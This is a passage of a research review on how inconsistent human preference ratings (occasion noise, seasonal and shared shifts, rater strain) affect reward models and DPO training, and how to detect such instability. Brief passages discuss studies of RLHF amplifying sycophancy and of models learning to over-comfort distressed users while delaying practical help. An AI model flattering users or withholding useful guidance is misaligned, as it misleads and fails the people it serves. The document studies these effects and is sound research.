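Ghafouri and colleagues' most important claim is that inconsistency biases harm ratings in one direction. If this is right, averaging more raters wouldn't remove the bias. The evidence comes from a measure of inconsistency that doesn't use the seven pairs.

Three AI models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme in which that rater had scored at least five prompts, they calculated:

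inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same rater's scores

The ratio is near 0 when a rater gave all the prompts in a theme similar scores, and near 1 when the scores within a theme varied as much as the rater's scores in general. The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Across raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65.

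With about 100 raters, the margin of error for that correlation runs from about −0.75 to −0.52, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The measure is weak because it doesn't involve asking anyone the same question twice. The invented example below has two raters and two themes, with two mild and two severe prompts per theme.

| | Child safety | Office records | Average score | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
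| Rater who goes by theme | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Rater who goes by severity | 20, 20, 90, 90 | 10, 10, 50, 50 | 42.5 | about 1 |

Both raters might repeat their own scores exactly next week, but the second still counts as inconsistent and also looks more lenient because the mild prompts got low scores. PluriHarms is especially likely to produce this result because Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts at many levels of harm.

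The way people use the scale could add to the effect. Dividing by the variance of all of a rater's scores corrects for people who use only a narrow part of the scale, but not for a strict rater whose scores on dangerous themes are all near 100, where they have little room to vary.

Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model of the ratio also supports this. Of the variation that the raters' recorded traits leave unexplained, differences between themes account for about half and differences between raters for only 11%. The ratio therefore depends more on which prompts are in a theme than on who rates them. Age, politics, education and other traits hardly predicted it.

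The 13-point difference is real, but it may mean only that people who judge by theme are stricter than people who distinguish between mild and severe requests. Researchers would have to give the same raters the same prompts again to find out whether those who change their answers are more lenient.

The figure of 18.6% for changed verdicts needs a similar correction. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with a score of 50 separating harmful from harmless. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7%). The published 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two. If so, removing the less consistent raters changed only about one verdict in nine. This also removed half of the raters,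 which is more drastic than excluding a few unreliable people.

Dropping any half of the raters would change some verdicts. If the share of raters who call a prompt harmful were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the 150 prompts, keeping a random half of the 100 raters would change about six verdicts. The number would probably be higher in PluriHarms, because Li and colleagues favored borderline prompts. Repeating the analysis with random halves would show how many of the 17 changes are due to chance.

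### Retests of choices between AI answers

A better way to measure instability is to bring raters back on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) did this with the kind of choice that developers use for training. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored personal information about the participant, and the other didn't. Participants could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same.

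Ten people came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Pairs | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| Both together | 75 | 68.0% |

The difference between strong and slight preferences is in the direction the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but it could be due to chance. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.17, and even that treats the 75 judgments as independent, although they came from only ten people.

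The 32% of cases outside the 68% include ties as well as reversed preferences, because someone who said "about the same" on the second occasion counted as not preferring the same answer. In the main dataset, 18% of the judgments were ties. A person who called a tie that often and otherwise chose at random would prefer the same answer again only 41% of the time, so even the slight preferences were probably better than guesses.

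On the other hand, the researchers had picked pairs in which the personal information substantially changed the answer. Raters might be less consistent about two answers that are nearly alike. Even when people had called one answer much better, about a quarter of the choices changed within three days.

Because of these results, the researchers used only the strong preferences, 291 of 821 judgments, to train and test their reward model. A developer who keeps only clear preferences can therefore lose much of the data, whether or not the resulting model is better.

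Retests of other kinds of ratings have also found a lot of change. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), two people rescored 250 texts for subjectivity, from 0 to 100, four months after first scoring them. Their new scores correlated with their old ones at only 0.58 and 0.42. Neither remembered the earlier scores. One suspected that a run of subjective texts had made them look for signs of objectivity in the next one, so the order of the texts may have affected the scores.

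These correlations are probably lower than ordinary texts would produce. Gailit and colleagues chose 220 of the 250 texts because one rater's original score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. This selects unusual scores, which tend to move back towards the middle when people rate again. The two raters' new scores agreed better with each other (0.68) than with their own old scores, which fits this explanation. But scores for the other 30 texts, which had caused less disagreement, also changed, mostly by up to 25 points. A 15-point cutoff would therefore count some ordinary variation on a 0–100 scale as inconsistency.

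Experts' labels can be unstable too. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert relabeled three Sumerian myths over several months using a scheme the expert had designed, and kappa between the sets of labels was only 0.17 to 0.29.

Some high reliability figures come from splitting one set of answers rather than from a retest. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people react to advertising in chatbot answers, reports a reliability of about 0.97. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly splitting their data into random halves and comparing the average preferences in each half. The result shows that a similar group of people answering at the same time would give nearly the same averages. This method can't detect whether the averages would change in another month, because any shared shift would affect both halves equally.

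### What the datasets record

Measuring instability requires a consistent ID for each rater, a timestamp for each rating, and some repeated items, and few datasets have all three.

| Dataset | Information about the rater | Repeated items |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | An ID for each participant, and the date and time of each conversation | Accidental, and probably often on the same screen |
| PluriHarms | Each person's scores for all 150 prompts, with personal traits | No identical prompts, but seven similar pairs |
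| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Each participant's choices | 75 pairs after three days |
| Gailit and colleagues | Each rater's scores | 250 texts after four months |

Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items, reworded items or dates needed for such an analysis. Among the other public datasets that Kirk and colleagues compare, DICES has demographic information for several raters per conversation, which helps explain disagreement between people. OpenConvos contributors can choose to provide such information. Demographic information doesn't show whether someone would give the same answer again.

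Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on AI answers, records the date of each vote, so Kirk and colleagues could pick out the 9,804 votes from the month they collected PRISM. Researchers could use these dates to look for changes over the year, but as with the YourMorals questionnaires, different people may visit in different months. The AI models and the questions also change.

No published study seems to have measured the effect of season, mood or news on the labels in a preference dataset. PRISM can't show a seasonal effect because all its ratings come from one month. Its prompts do suggest that news affects what people ask about, since the Israel–Palestine conflict was a common topic in the weeks after the war in Gaza began. But participants wrote their own prompts, so a comparison with another month would mix a change in topics with any change in judgment. Researchers could use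 the timestamps to compare mornings with evenings, although participants chose when to take part and nobody recorded their mood.

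## How unstable ratings pass into trained models

No published study seems to have traced an unstable moral judgment from a rater to a trained model. But researchers can calculate which errors should cancel out, and they can deliberately corrupt labels to see how the model changes.

### Which errors average out

When a developer averages many ratings, the errors from raters' leanings, the date and occasion noise each shrink with the number of independent draws in the data. If n raters each judge an item k times, and the work is spread over T separate periods, the average contains n leanings, nk occasions and T dates. Leaving out a fixed wording, whose effect never averages out:

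error variance of the average = S/T + R/n + O/(nk)

S is the variance of the shared shift between periods, R the variance of stable leanings between raters, and O the variance of occasion noise. The formula assumes that the shifts in different periods are unrelated. Binding values peak in both March and September, so for those values the two months would hardly count as separate periods.

Season accounted for about 0.0064 of the variance in individual Americans' binding values, which leaves about 0.99 for R and O together. If n raters each answer once in the same period, the error variance is 0.0064 + 0.99/n. The two terms are equal at about 155 raters.

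| Raters in one period | Variance from the season | Variance from raters and occasions | Season's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0064 | 0.199 | 3% |
| 50 | 0.0064 | 0.020 | 24% |
| 155 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.0064 | 0.0010 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 0.0064 | 0.0001 | 98% |

With five raters per item, the season is a negligible part of the error in any one item's score. But a reward model also learns patterns across many items, such as how much people like answers that defer to authority. If 1,000 items involve that pattern and each has five labels from the same month, all 5,000 labels have the same seasonal shift.

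The crossing point depends heavily on S. If verdicts follow binding values only loosely, with the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, S falls to about 0.0006 and the crossing point rises to about 1,700 raters. Counting everything else that moved the weekly averages on YourMorals, including changes in who visited, would lower the crossing point to about 23 raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk approach the same problem through the *design effect*, a standard correction for surveys whose participants resemble one another:

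design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of raters in a group and ρ is the share of the variance that they have in common. Dividing n by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent raters. With 200 workers at one contractor and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so the 200 are equivalent to about 10 independent raters. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured ρ for people who compare AI answers. Even with a ρ of 0.0064, raters hired in one period would be equivalent to at most about 156 independent ones, however many were hired.

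### Following a shift through training

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also work out what a shift in the labels would do to the trained model. Suppose that a share p₀ of raters would normally prefer answer A to answer B. A fraction f of the labels comes from raters in a shifted state, in which the share preferring A is higher by δ. The share of labels that favor A is then:

p = p₀ + fδ

The reward model has to reproduce this share. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference between the two scores shows how much that difference changes:

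Δr = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

The last stage of training penalizes departures from the starting model with strength λ. The model that best balances reward against this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/λ). The shift therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(Δr/λ).

At the seasonal peak, 54.5% of raters would pick A on an item that otherwise divides them evenly. If all the labels come from that time of year, f is 1 and δ is 0.045. A's score rises by 0.18 relative to B's, and with λ at 0.1 the odds of A rise about sixfold (exp(1.8) ≈ 6). A model that would have written A and B equally often would now write A about 86% of the time. The table also shows two smaller shifts.

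| Share preferring A | Rise in score difference | Odds multiplied by (λ = 1) | Odds multiplied by (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.4%, if the season acts through a loosely related value | 0.06 | 1.06 | 1.8 |
| 53%, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's own example | 0.12 | 1.13 | 3.3 |
| 54.5%, the full seasonal swing | 0.18 | 1.20 | 6.1 |

A small shift like the one behind this sixfold rise matters mainly where two kinds of answer would otherwise be nearly tied, because training magnifies real differences in the same way. In the first section's example, 69% of raters preferred the answer that declined to help read a partner's messages, and the scores differed by 0.8. With λ at 0.1, training would raise the odds in favor of that answer by a factor of about 3,000 even without the shift, so another factor of six would make no practical difference.

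The calculation also idealizes training. It assumes that the reward model fits this pair's share exactly, although the model has to fit thousands of other pairs at once. It assumes that the language model reaches the best compromise, although developers stop training much earlier. One experiment described below used a penalty strength of 0.01, and at that strength the formula would turn the 0.18 into odds more than ten million times higher. The calculation also covers only one round of training, and later rounds with other raters could dilute or reverse the shift.

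Even the direction of the effect can be uncertain. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same framework to study models that agree too readily with their users. When training changes the model only slightly, the average difference in reward between agreeing and disagreeing answers determines which kind becomes more common. When training changes the model a lot, a few answers with unusually high scores can outweigh the average and reverse the result.

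### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk developed these equations for their hypothesis that prolonged strain makes raters favor comforting answers. These answers acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions, mirror the user's emotion and delay practical advice. A model trained on these preferences would comfort distressed users at length and be slow to point them towards help.

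The strain could affect the labels in two ways. Workers might spend some of their time labeling violent or abusive material and carry the effects into other tasks, in which case their choices should depend on their earlier assignments. Or the comparisons themselves might involve self-harm, abuse or violence, in which case their choices should change within a session as distressing prompts accumulate.

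The evidence so far is indirect. Research and news reports document psychological strain among content moderators and safety labelers. It is unknown whether people who compare chatbot answers work under similar conditions, or whether those conditions affect their choices.

One of the paper's five predictions is that raters' preference for unconditional comfort grows with their exposure to distressing content. Only the companies have the data needed to test this. The other four predictions are about how finished models behave. For example, the comforting style should be strongest in replies to distressed users and absent from replies to factual questions, whereas training for general warmth should make a model warmer everywhere.

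That contrast is weak because a company that wanted a considerate chatbot would also want most of the comfort to go to people in distress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list deliberate design among the alternative explanations. Their proposed pilot study would compare three stages in the training of one public model, Tulu 3. The comparison could show whether their measures of comforting style work, but not what caused the style. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3, so the style could have passed from one model to another without any strained human taking part.

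If the hypothesis is right, an ordinary quality check would not detect the problem. Developers usually test a reward model on labels kept out of training. If those labels come from the same strained raters, a reward model that has learned the bias will score well.

### Errors at random

Occasion noise is easier to study, because researchers can imitate it by reversing some of the labels at random. If a share e of the labels flips, and a share p would otherwise have favored A, the recorded share is:

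recorded share = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

Random reversals move the share towards one half, but not past it unless e exceeds 50%. With 20% of labels reversed, the 69% from the earlier example becomes 61%, and the reward model still scores the right answer higher, but by 0.46 instead of 0.8.

The developer can make up for this with more labels. The signal is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so measuring a close pair with the same precision takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. On the least stable pair in Boerstler and colleagues' second kidney study, about 14% of answers departed from the person's usual one. An e of 0.14 would nearly double the number of labels needed.

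In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between chatbot answers, and trained two small reward models on the altered data. The average score difference between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. These results roughly match the formula, which predicts 25% for close pairs and somewhat less for clear ones.

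Accuracy at predicting people's choices hardly changed. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and its accuracy stayed above 61% even with 30% reversed. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore overlook a large loss in signal strength.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the selection helped, and with half of them reversed it was no better than picking at random. Wu measured answer quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the test measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

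Wu also stresses that every reward model, even the one trained on 50% reversed labels, gave its chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This was inevitable, because adding candidates can't lower the highest score. Older experiments by Gao and colleagues, published in 2023, are more informative. A language model trained against a learned reward kept gaining reward after its score from a larger reference model had started to fall. This showed that optimizing an imperfect reward model too hard can make answers worse, but the experiments weren't about unstable raters.

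Reversing the labels on the clearest 30% of pairs left the signal largely intact, but reversing those on the closest 30% nearly destroyed it. This is a concern because the kidney studies showed that people waver most on close pairs. But Wu reversed all of the closest pairs, whereas raters who tossed a coin would reverse only about half, which would make their labels on those pairs uninformative rather than consistently wrong.

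Other experiments have found considerable tolerance for random errors in ratings. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a reward model on human comparisons graded from −3 to 3 and replaced some of the grades with random ones. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 84% to 80% with a quarter of the grades replaced, and to 76% with half replaced. Accuracy on the benchmark's safety questions fell only from 90% to 88%, even with half replaced. A random grade has the opposite sign only three times in seven, so replacing half of the grades reverses about a fifth of the preferences.

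The same experiment tested what Afsharrad and colleagues call systematic shift noise, which moved each grade one step up or down with equal probability. It had almost no effect on accuracy, even when it changed every grade. The name is misleading because the changes cancelled out, as occasion noise does. The result is therefore not evidence that reward models tolerate a shared shift in one direction.

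In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), about a third of 300,000 labels differed from what a noiseless rater would have chosen. Performance still followed the predicted trend, though slightly less closely. The researchers suspect that averaging out the noise would take more labels.

It is hard to say how much random error real datasets contain. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels in HH-RLHF at 39%. When Wu's 50 participants compared some of the same answers, they agreed with the existing labels 56% of the time. Neither figure separates inconsistency in one person's judgments from disagreement between people. Both suggest that Wu's starting point of 0% means only that no errors had been added, and that the dataset already contained some.

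### Errors with a pattern

Reversed labels give a model something to learn only when the reversals follow a pattern. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random and patterned reversals by training a language model on HH-RLHF with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that doesn't use a separate reward model. They reversed labels at random in one condition, and in the other they reversed them by answer length so that shorter answers seemed better. The table shows how accurately the trained model predicted people's choices.

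| Labels reversed | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Reversing 10% of the labels based on answer length did more harm than reversing 40% at random, and left the model barely better than guessing. The figures don't fall steadily, so each is probably uncertain by a few points, but the gap of more than ten points at the 10% level is hard to attribute to chance. If all of those reversals favored shorter answers, the share of comparisons won by shorter answers would have risen by ten percentage points. The full seasonal swing is about half that and would apply only to items that involve binding values.

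Methods designed for noisy labels don't reliably solve this problem. In the same study, one such method, Dr. DPO, did better than ordinary DPO at every level of random reversal. But when 40% of labels were reversed based on length, its accuracy fell to 44.9%, worse than guessing. The method tested in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) held up better because it estimates each label's chance of being reversed from features such as length. But a developer has to know which features to include, and nobody knows which features of an answer appeal more to raters in March than in June.

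*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) introduces a method that gives less weight to labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions, and can even reverse them. The method was tested in simulations where the true preferences were known. When some labels had been wrongly reversed depending on an irrelevant feature, ordinary DPO learned a direction of preference that was off by 0.591 radians on average. The new method reduced this to 0.566, compared with 0.153 for training on the correct labels, so it removed only about 6% of the error caused by the wrong labels.

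The method can't do much about a shared shift because it finds errors by comparing each label with the model's own predictions. If most labels are biased in the same direction, the model learns that bias, and labels without it start to look like errors.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) give the clearest demonstration of a model learning a bias that raters share. They signed each answer in a dataset with a first name and simulated 60 raters who, on average, favored answers signed with a woman's name. Given two otherwise equal answers, one signed with a woman's name and one with a man's, a rater with the average bias would choose the woman's about 73% of the time. The model used women's and men's names about equally often before DPO, but afterward the probability of a woman's name was 96%.

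The names also signaled race, and a third of the simulated raters had the opposite racial preference from the rest. The model still increased its use of names associated with Black people from about half of the time to 99%. The raters' disagreement did not prevent this shift, because the model learned from their average.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that the votes alone can't reveal the size of a bias that all the raters share. If everyone favors a certain feature equally, the data look exactly as they would if that feature made answers better. Likewise, a shift that affects a whole month of labels looks the same as a real preference within that month's data.

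The results were less predictable with real raters. Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people judged pairs of answers. Raters preferred longer answers about 73% of the time, and preferred answers with formatting, such as headings and bullet points, about as often. DPO made a small model's answers a third longer but raised the share with formatting only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs. The size of a bias in the labels is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's behavior will change, whatever the formula for an ideal model implies.

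### The case that training already copes

Many researchers would reply that current methods already handle unstable raters. The Bradley–Terry model was built to describe wavering, since it treats every choice as partly random. Ghafouri and colleagues, who criticize preference data in general, accept that someone who picks option A in 75% of contexts can have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible.

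Recent results support this reply. Luo and colleagues randomly reversed some of the labels in a set of about 20,000 comparisons and trained a language model on the set. A separate AI judge compared this model's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. A score of 50% means the two were equally good.

| Labels reversed at random | Ordinary DPO | PLC-DPO | Luo and colleagues' method |
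|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

Ordinary DPO got steadily worse as more labels were reversed, but the other two methods did better with 30% of the labels reversed than ordinary DPO did with none. They also beat ordinary DPO slightly when no labels were reversed, so part of their advantage is unrelated to noise. The experiment used one small model, and an AI had supplied the original preferences, but the result suggests that a developer can train a good model on data with far more random error than most retests of moral judgments would imply.

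The reply is convincing for occasion noise. Raters who waver make each label less informative, so collecting enough labels costs more. They can also make a model worse at predicting a particular person's judgments, as happened in the kidney studies, but there is little evidence that they bias a model trained on many people's judgments.

The reply doesn't apply to shared shifts, because the favorable experiments all used errors that cancel out. Shared shifts can be ignored only if they are small. The bias that Ferrara and colleagues planted was 1.0 on the scale of reward differences, more than five times the 0.18 from the full seasonal swing and about eighteen times the 0.06 from the more realistic one. Collecting labels throughout the year would dilute the seasonal shift further. A news event could produce a larger shift on a narrow topic, and that shift would not be diluted if a developer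 collected all the labels on the topic in the following month.

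## How to detect instability while ratings are collected

Occasion noise mostly makes training more expensive, while a model can learn a shared shift. Developers can rarely tell from a finished dataset which of the two it contains, so they have to test for them while collecting ratings. The basic method is to repeat a question with one thing changed, such as the day or the wording, and see whether the answer changes.

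### What each design can reveal

| Design | What changes | What a difference can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Same rater and item, minutes later | Almost nothing | Carelessness, misreading or a faulty interface |
| Same rater and item, weeks later | The occasion | Occasion noise, plus any lasting change of view |
| Same items every week, whoever the raters are | The date | Shared shifts, or a change in who is rating |
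| Same rater, reworded item | The wording | Framing effects |
| Same panel of raters on several dates | The date | Changes in the people themselves |

These designs work best together, because a changed answer can have more than one cause. Suppose that 5% of answers change when raters see an item again within minutes, 20% change after two weeks, and 30% change after two weeks with new wording. Time accounts for roughly 15 points and the wording for roughly 10. Without the first two figures, a developer might attribute all 30 points to the wording.

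Boerstler and colleagues built several checks into their second kidney study. The six repeated pairs appeared twice in each session, so the researchers could compare answers within a day and across days. Two of the 60 questions were attention checks, in which one patient would lose years of life by getting the kidney. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend showing items in random order, which helps catch people who answer with as little effort as possible.

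The items in the third row are *anchor items*, which stay the same throughout the project. An anchor is useful only if its ratings can change. Almost everyone gives the same answer to an easy kidney pair, so a shift across raters would barely change its ratings, but it could change those of an evenly divided item by several percentage points. Anchors should also cover many subjects, because news mostly affects ratings of related items. The text of the chatbot's answers has to stay fixed too, or an update to the chatbot will look like a change in the raters.

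Raters who see the same anchors every week will start to recognize them. A developer could write 40 anchors and give each rater a different four each week, so that all 40 are in use every week but no rater sees the same one twice within ten weeks.

A returning panel can show whether raters changed their minds or different raters took part, which anchors alone can't show. Suppose the average anchor score rises from 60 in June to 65 in December. Half of the June raters come back, and their average rises from 62 to 63. The other half, who averaged 58, leave, and their replacements average 67. If the replacements' views have also risen by 1 point since June, 1 point of the increase comes from raters changing their views and the other 4 come from the change in who took part.

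Repeated questioning can change how people answer. To check for this, a developer can recruit everyone at the start and randomly assign each person to begin in June or December. If nobody dropped out, the only difference between the two groups in December would be that one had done the task before.

### Remembered answers

Someone who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it without thinking about the question again, which makes the ratings look steadier than they are. If a share m of raters do this, and they would otherwise have changed their answers as often as everyone else:

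observed disagreement = (1 − m) × true disagreement

Survey researchers estimate m by asking people whether they remember their earlier answer and then asking them to reproduce it. People who say they don't remember often get it right anyway, by luck or because their view hasn't changed. Researchers estimate how much memory contributes by subtracting this group's success rate from that of people who say they remember. The estimate may be too high, since people who say they remember may also hold firmer views.

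In *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) repeated a question about 20 minutes and 127 questions after first asking it. They found that 60% of people could reproduce their answer and estimated that 17% did so from memory. If 17% of people repeat a remembered answer, a true disagreement of 20% would appear as 16.6%. They also had some participants spend a minute judging whether sentences were grammatical, to try to disrupt their memory, but it made no difference.

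People forget their earlier answers over time, although researchers disagree about how quickly. In *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) describe a Dutch experiment in which about 70% of people reproduced their answers after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. Rettig and Struminskaya suggest that two weeks may be too short to prevent memory effects. In their own German study, some people still remembered their answers after four months, but far fewer than in studies that repeated questions within one survey. People remembered extreme answers best.

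*How Long Do Participants Remember What They Said?* is more reassuring. It tested 554 people at intervals ranging from immediately afterwards to more than two months later, and concluded that people don't remember their previous answers. The survey researcher Höhne found that people recalled more when they saw the response scale again, and suggested that earlier studies may have overestimated memory effects. But a retest normally shows the scale again, so the higher estimates may be the ones that apply to raters.

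Rating work has an advantage here because the items resemble one another. Schwarz and colleagues report that in the Dutch research, memory effects disappeared after about 24 minutes when the questions in between were on similar topics, and after 80 minutes when they weren't. Those estimates exclude people who had given extreme answers.

Disguising the repeats, as in the kidney studies, also helps. This is harder with chatbot answers, because a developer can swap the positions of two answers but can't shuffle the sentences within them, and a striking paragraph is probably easier to recognize than a table of numbers. If some raters favor the answer on the left, swapping the sides will change their choices, and the analysis will count this as occasion noise unless it accounts for position.

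Longer gaps between ratings leave more time for people to change their minds. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which self-agreement fell as the gap grew, one over minutes to days and the other over one week to one month. Fading memory and real changes of opinion would both produce this pattern. Abercrombie and colleagues chose two weeks for their own retest, which seems a sensible compromise for measuring occasion noise.

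Many published self-agreement figures come from much shorter gaps. Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 papers on language technology that report self-agreement. Fifteen don't give enough information to work out the gap, and in most of the others, raters repeated items within the same session. Those figures mainly measure how careful the raters were and how well they remembered their earlier answers, so they don't show that the labels would be the same next month.

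### Separating the date from the item and the rater

Once the ratings are in, a *mixed-effects model* can estimate several influences together:

rating = overall average + item effect + rater effect + date effect + remainder

The item, rater and date effects are the same as those in the first section's example. The model treats the effects of each kind as draws from a bell curve, so it pulls estimates based on few ratings towards the average. Boerstler and colleagues used a simpler version of the model to check that close choices were still linked to unstable answers after allowing for differences between participants.

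The model can't correct for badly arranged data collection. If all the questions about weapons are rated in December and all the questions about cooking in June, December will look harsh whether or not the raters have become harsher. Assigning items to dates at random prevents this, and so does assigning raters at random. A company that has to label new prompts as they come in can at least randomize the anchors.

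Unless raters judge exactly the same item more than once, the unexplained variation in their ratings mixes occasion noise with each rater's settled view of that item. A person who is lenient in general but strict about gambling will therefore seem erratic. Repeats let the analyst add an effect for each combination of rater and item, which leaves variation that is closer to occasion noise.

When raters choose between two answers, the analyst first has to code each pair by a feature, such as which answer is more comforting or defers more to authority, and then test whether the preference for that feature changes with the date. The coding is necessary because the labels "A" and "B" are arbitrary, so how often raters choose A in December doesn't show what they prefer. This test will miss a shift in any feature that nobody coded.

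A *permutation test* checks whether the date effects are larger than chance would produce. Suppose 600 people each rate the anchors in one randomly assigned week out of 12. The analyst measures how much the weekly averages differ, then shuffles the people among the weeks 10,000 times and repeats the measurement after each shuffle. If the averages differ at least as much as they did in the real data in only 1% of the shuffles, the week probably mattered. The shuffle has to keep each person's ratings together, because 50 ratings from one strict person are not 50 independent pieces of evidence.

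Some shifts have ordinary causes inside the company. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for sudden changes in the labels around the dates of new instructions, new chatbot versions and changes in a contractor's policies. One way to find sudden changes is to split the data at every possible date, compare the averages before and after, and keep the date with the biggest difference. The biggest of 51 differences will look large even in random data, so the analyst should compare it with the biggest difference in each shuffled dataset.

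A jump in ratings on the day the instructions changed probably comes from the new instructions. Keeping some raters on the old instructions for a few weeks would show whether it does. Without that overlap, a news story from the same week would explain the jump equally well.

### How many people and how many years

The full seasonal swing in Americans' binding values was about 0.23 standard deviations. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference d of that size at the usual 5% significance level. The required numbers are:

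different people at each date: n = 2 × 7.85 / d² people per date

the same people at both dates: n = 2(1 − r) × 7.85 / d² people in total

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance, and r is the correlation between a person's two answers. Asking the same people again helps because their stable leanings cancel out, and they cancel more when r is higher.

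| Difference to detect | Different people, per date | Same people twice, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23, the full seasonal swing in binding values | about 300 | about 90 |
| 0.069, the swing in a verdict loosely related to them | about 3,300 | about 1,000 |

The second row uses the same correlation of 0.3 between values and verdicts as the earlier seasonal calculations. This row is probably closer to what a developer would see with real items.

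Yes-or-no answers carry less information than scores, so they require more raters. Detecting the full swing on an evenly divided item, from 45.5% to 54.5%, takes about 480 different people per date instead of 300. If the same people rate on both dates, the number needed depends on how strongly their two ratings correlate. Single sacrificial dilemmas had a retest correlation of 0.66, which raises the number from 90 to about 100, and a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to about 150.

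People also drop out. Only 16 of the 30 crowdworkers who started the retest by Abercrombie and colleagues finished both rounds of all four tasks, although the rounds were just two weeks apart. At that rate, a developer would need to recruit about 170 people to end up with 90.

Surveying the same people repeatedly isn't prohibitively expensive. The German Internet Panel, which Rettig and Struminskaya used, surveys people every two months and pays €4 for each 20-to-25-minute survey, plus €10 for completing all six in a year. At those rates, paying 90 people for a year would cost about €3,060, excluding recruitment and staff. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that checking everything would be expensive and suggest repeating a small set of items, though they say nobody knows how few would be enough to be useful.

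These sample sizes are enough to show that ratings differ between two dates, but they can't show why. If ratings are stricter in March than in June, the cause could be the season, a crime in the news in March, or a gradual decline in strictness over the whole period.

In the YourMorals questionnaires, influences other than season and chance gave the weekly averages a variance of about 0.035, which is probably an overestimate. With that variance, the difference between two dates would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.035), or 0.26, however many people answered on each date. Even with no seasonal effect, two dates would differ by at least 0.23 nearly four times in ten. Surveying the same people each time would largely remove changes in who answers, but news events could still affect their answers.

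Solving this requires ratings from more dates, because adding people on each date barely helps. With that variance, comparing 300 people at one peak and 300 at one trough each year would take about 11 years to detect the full swing reliably, and even unlimited people would shorten this only to about 10. Using both peaks and both troughs would take about six years. Asking 50 people every week would be more efficient still, taking about 67 weeks if the cycle's timing is fixed in advance and each week's disturbance is unrelated to the next.

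The second condition is doubtful because a war or an election can dominate the news for months. One year of data also includes each month only once, so anything unusual that happened in March looks like an effect of the season. Detecting a seasonal effect therefore requires several years of data, even if the data is weekly.

A permutation test leads to a similar conclusion. If the season makes no difference, the peak and trough in each year are interchangeable. Swapping them independently in each of Y years gives 2^Y arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^Y, which is 0.06 after five years and 0.03 after six. A researcher who predicted the direction in advance could halve these values and stop after five years.

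### Auditing data that already exist

A developer with an old dataset can still learn something, depending on what it recorded.

| Information in the dataset | What an audit can look for | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps only | Changes in average ratings by date and topic | Whether people changed or different people answered |
| Timestamps and rater IDs | Changes within a session, and raters who shift at the same time | How much of the remaining variation is occasion noise |
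| Timestamps, rater IDs and repeated items | Self-agreement over short and long gaps | Why an answer changed |

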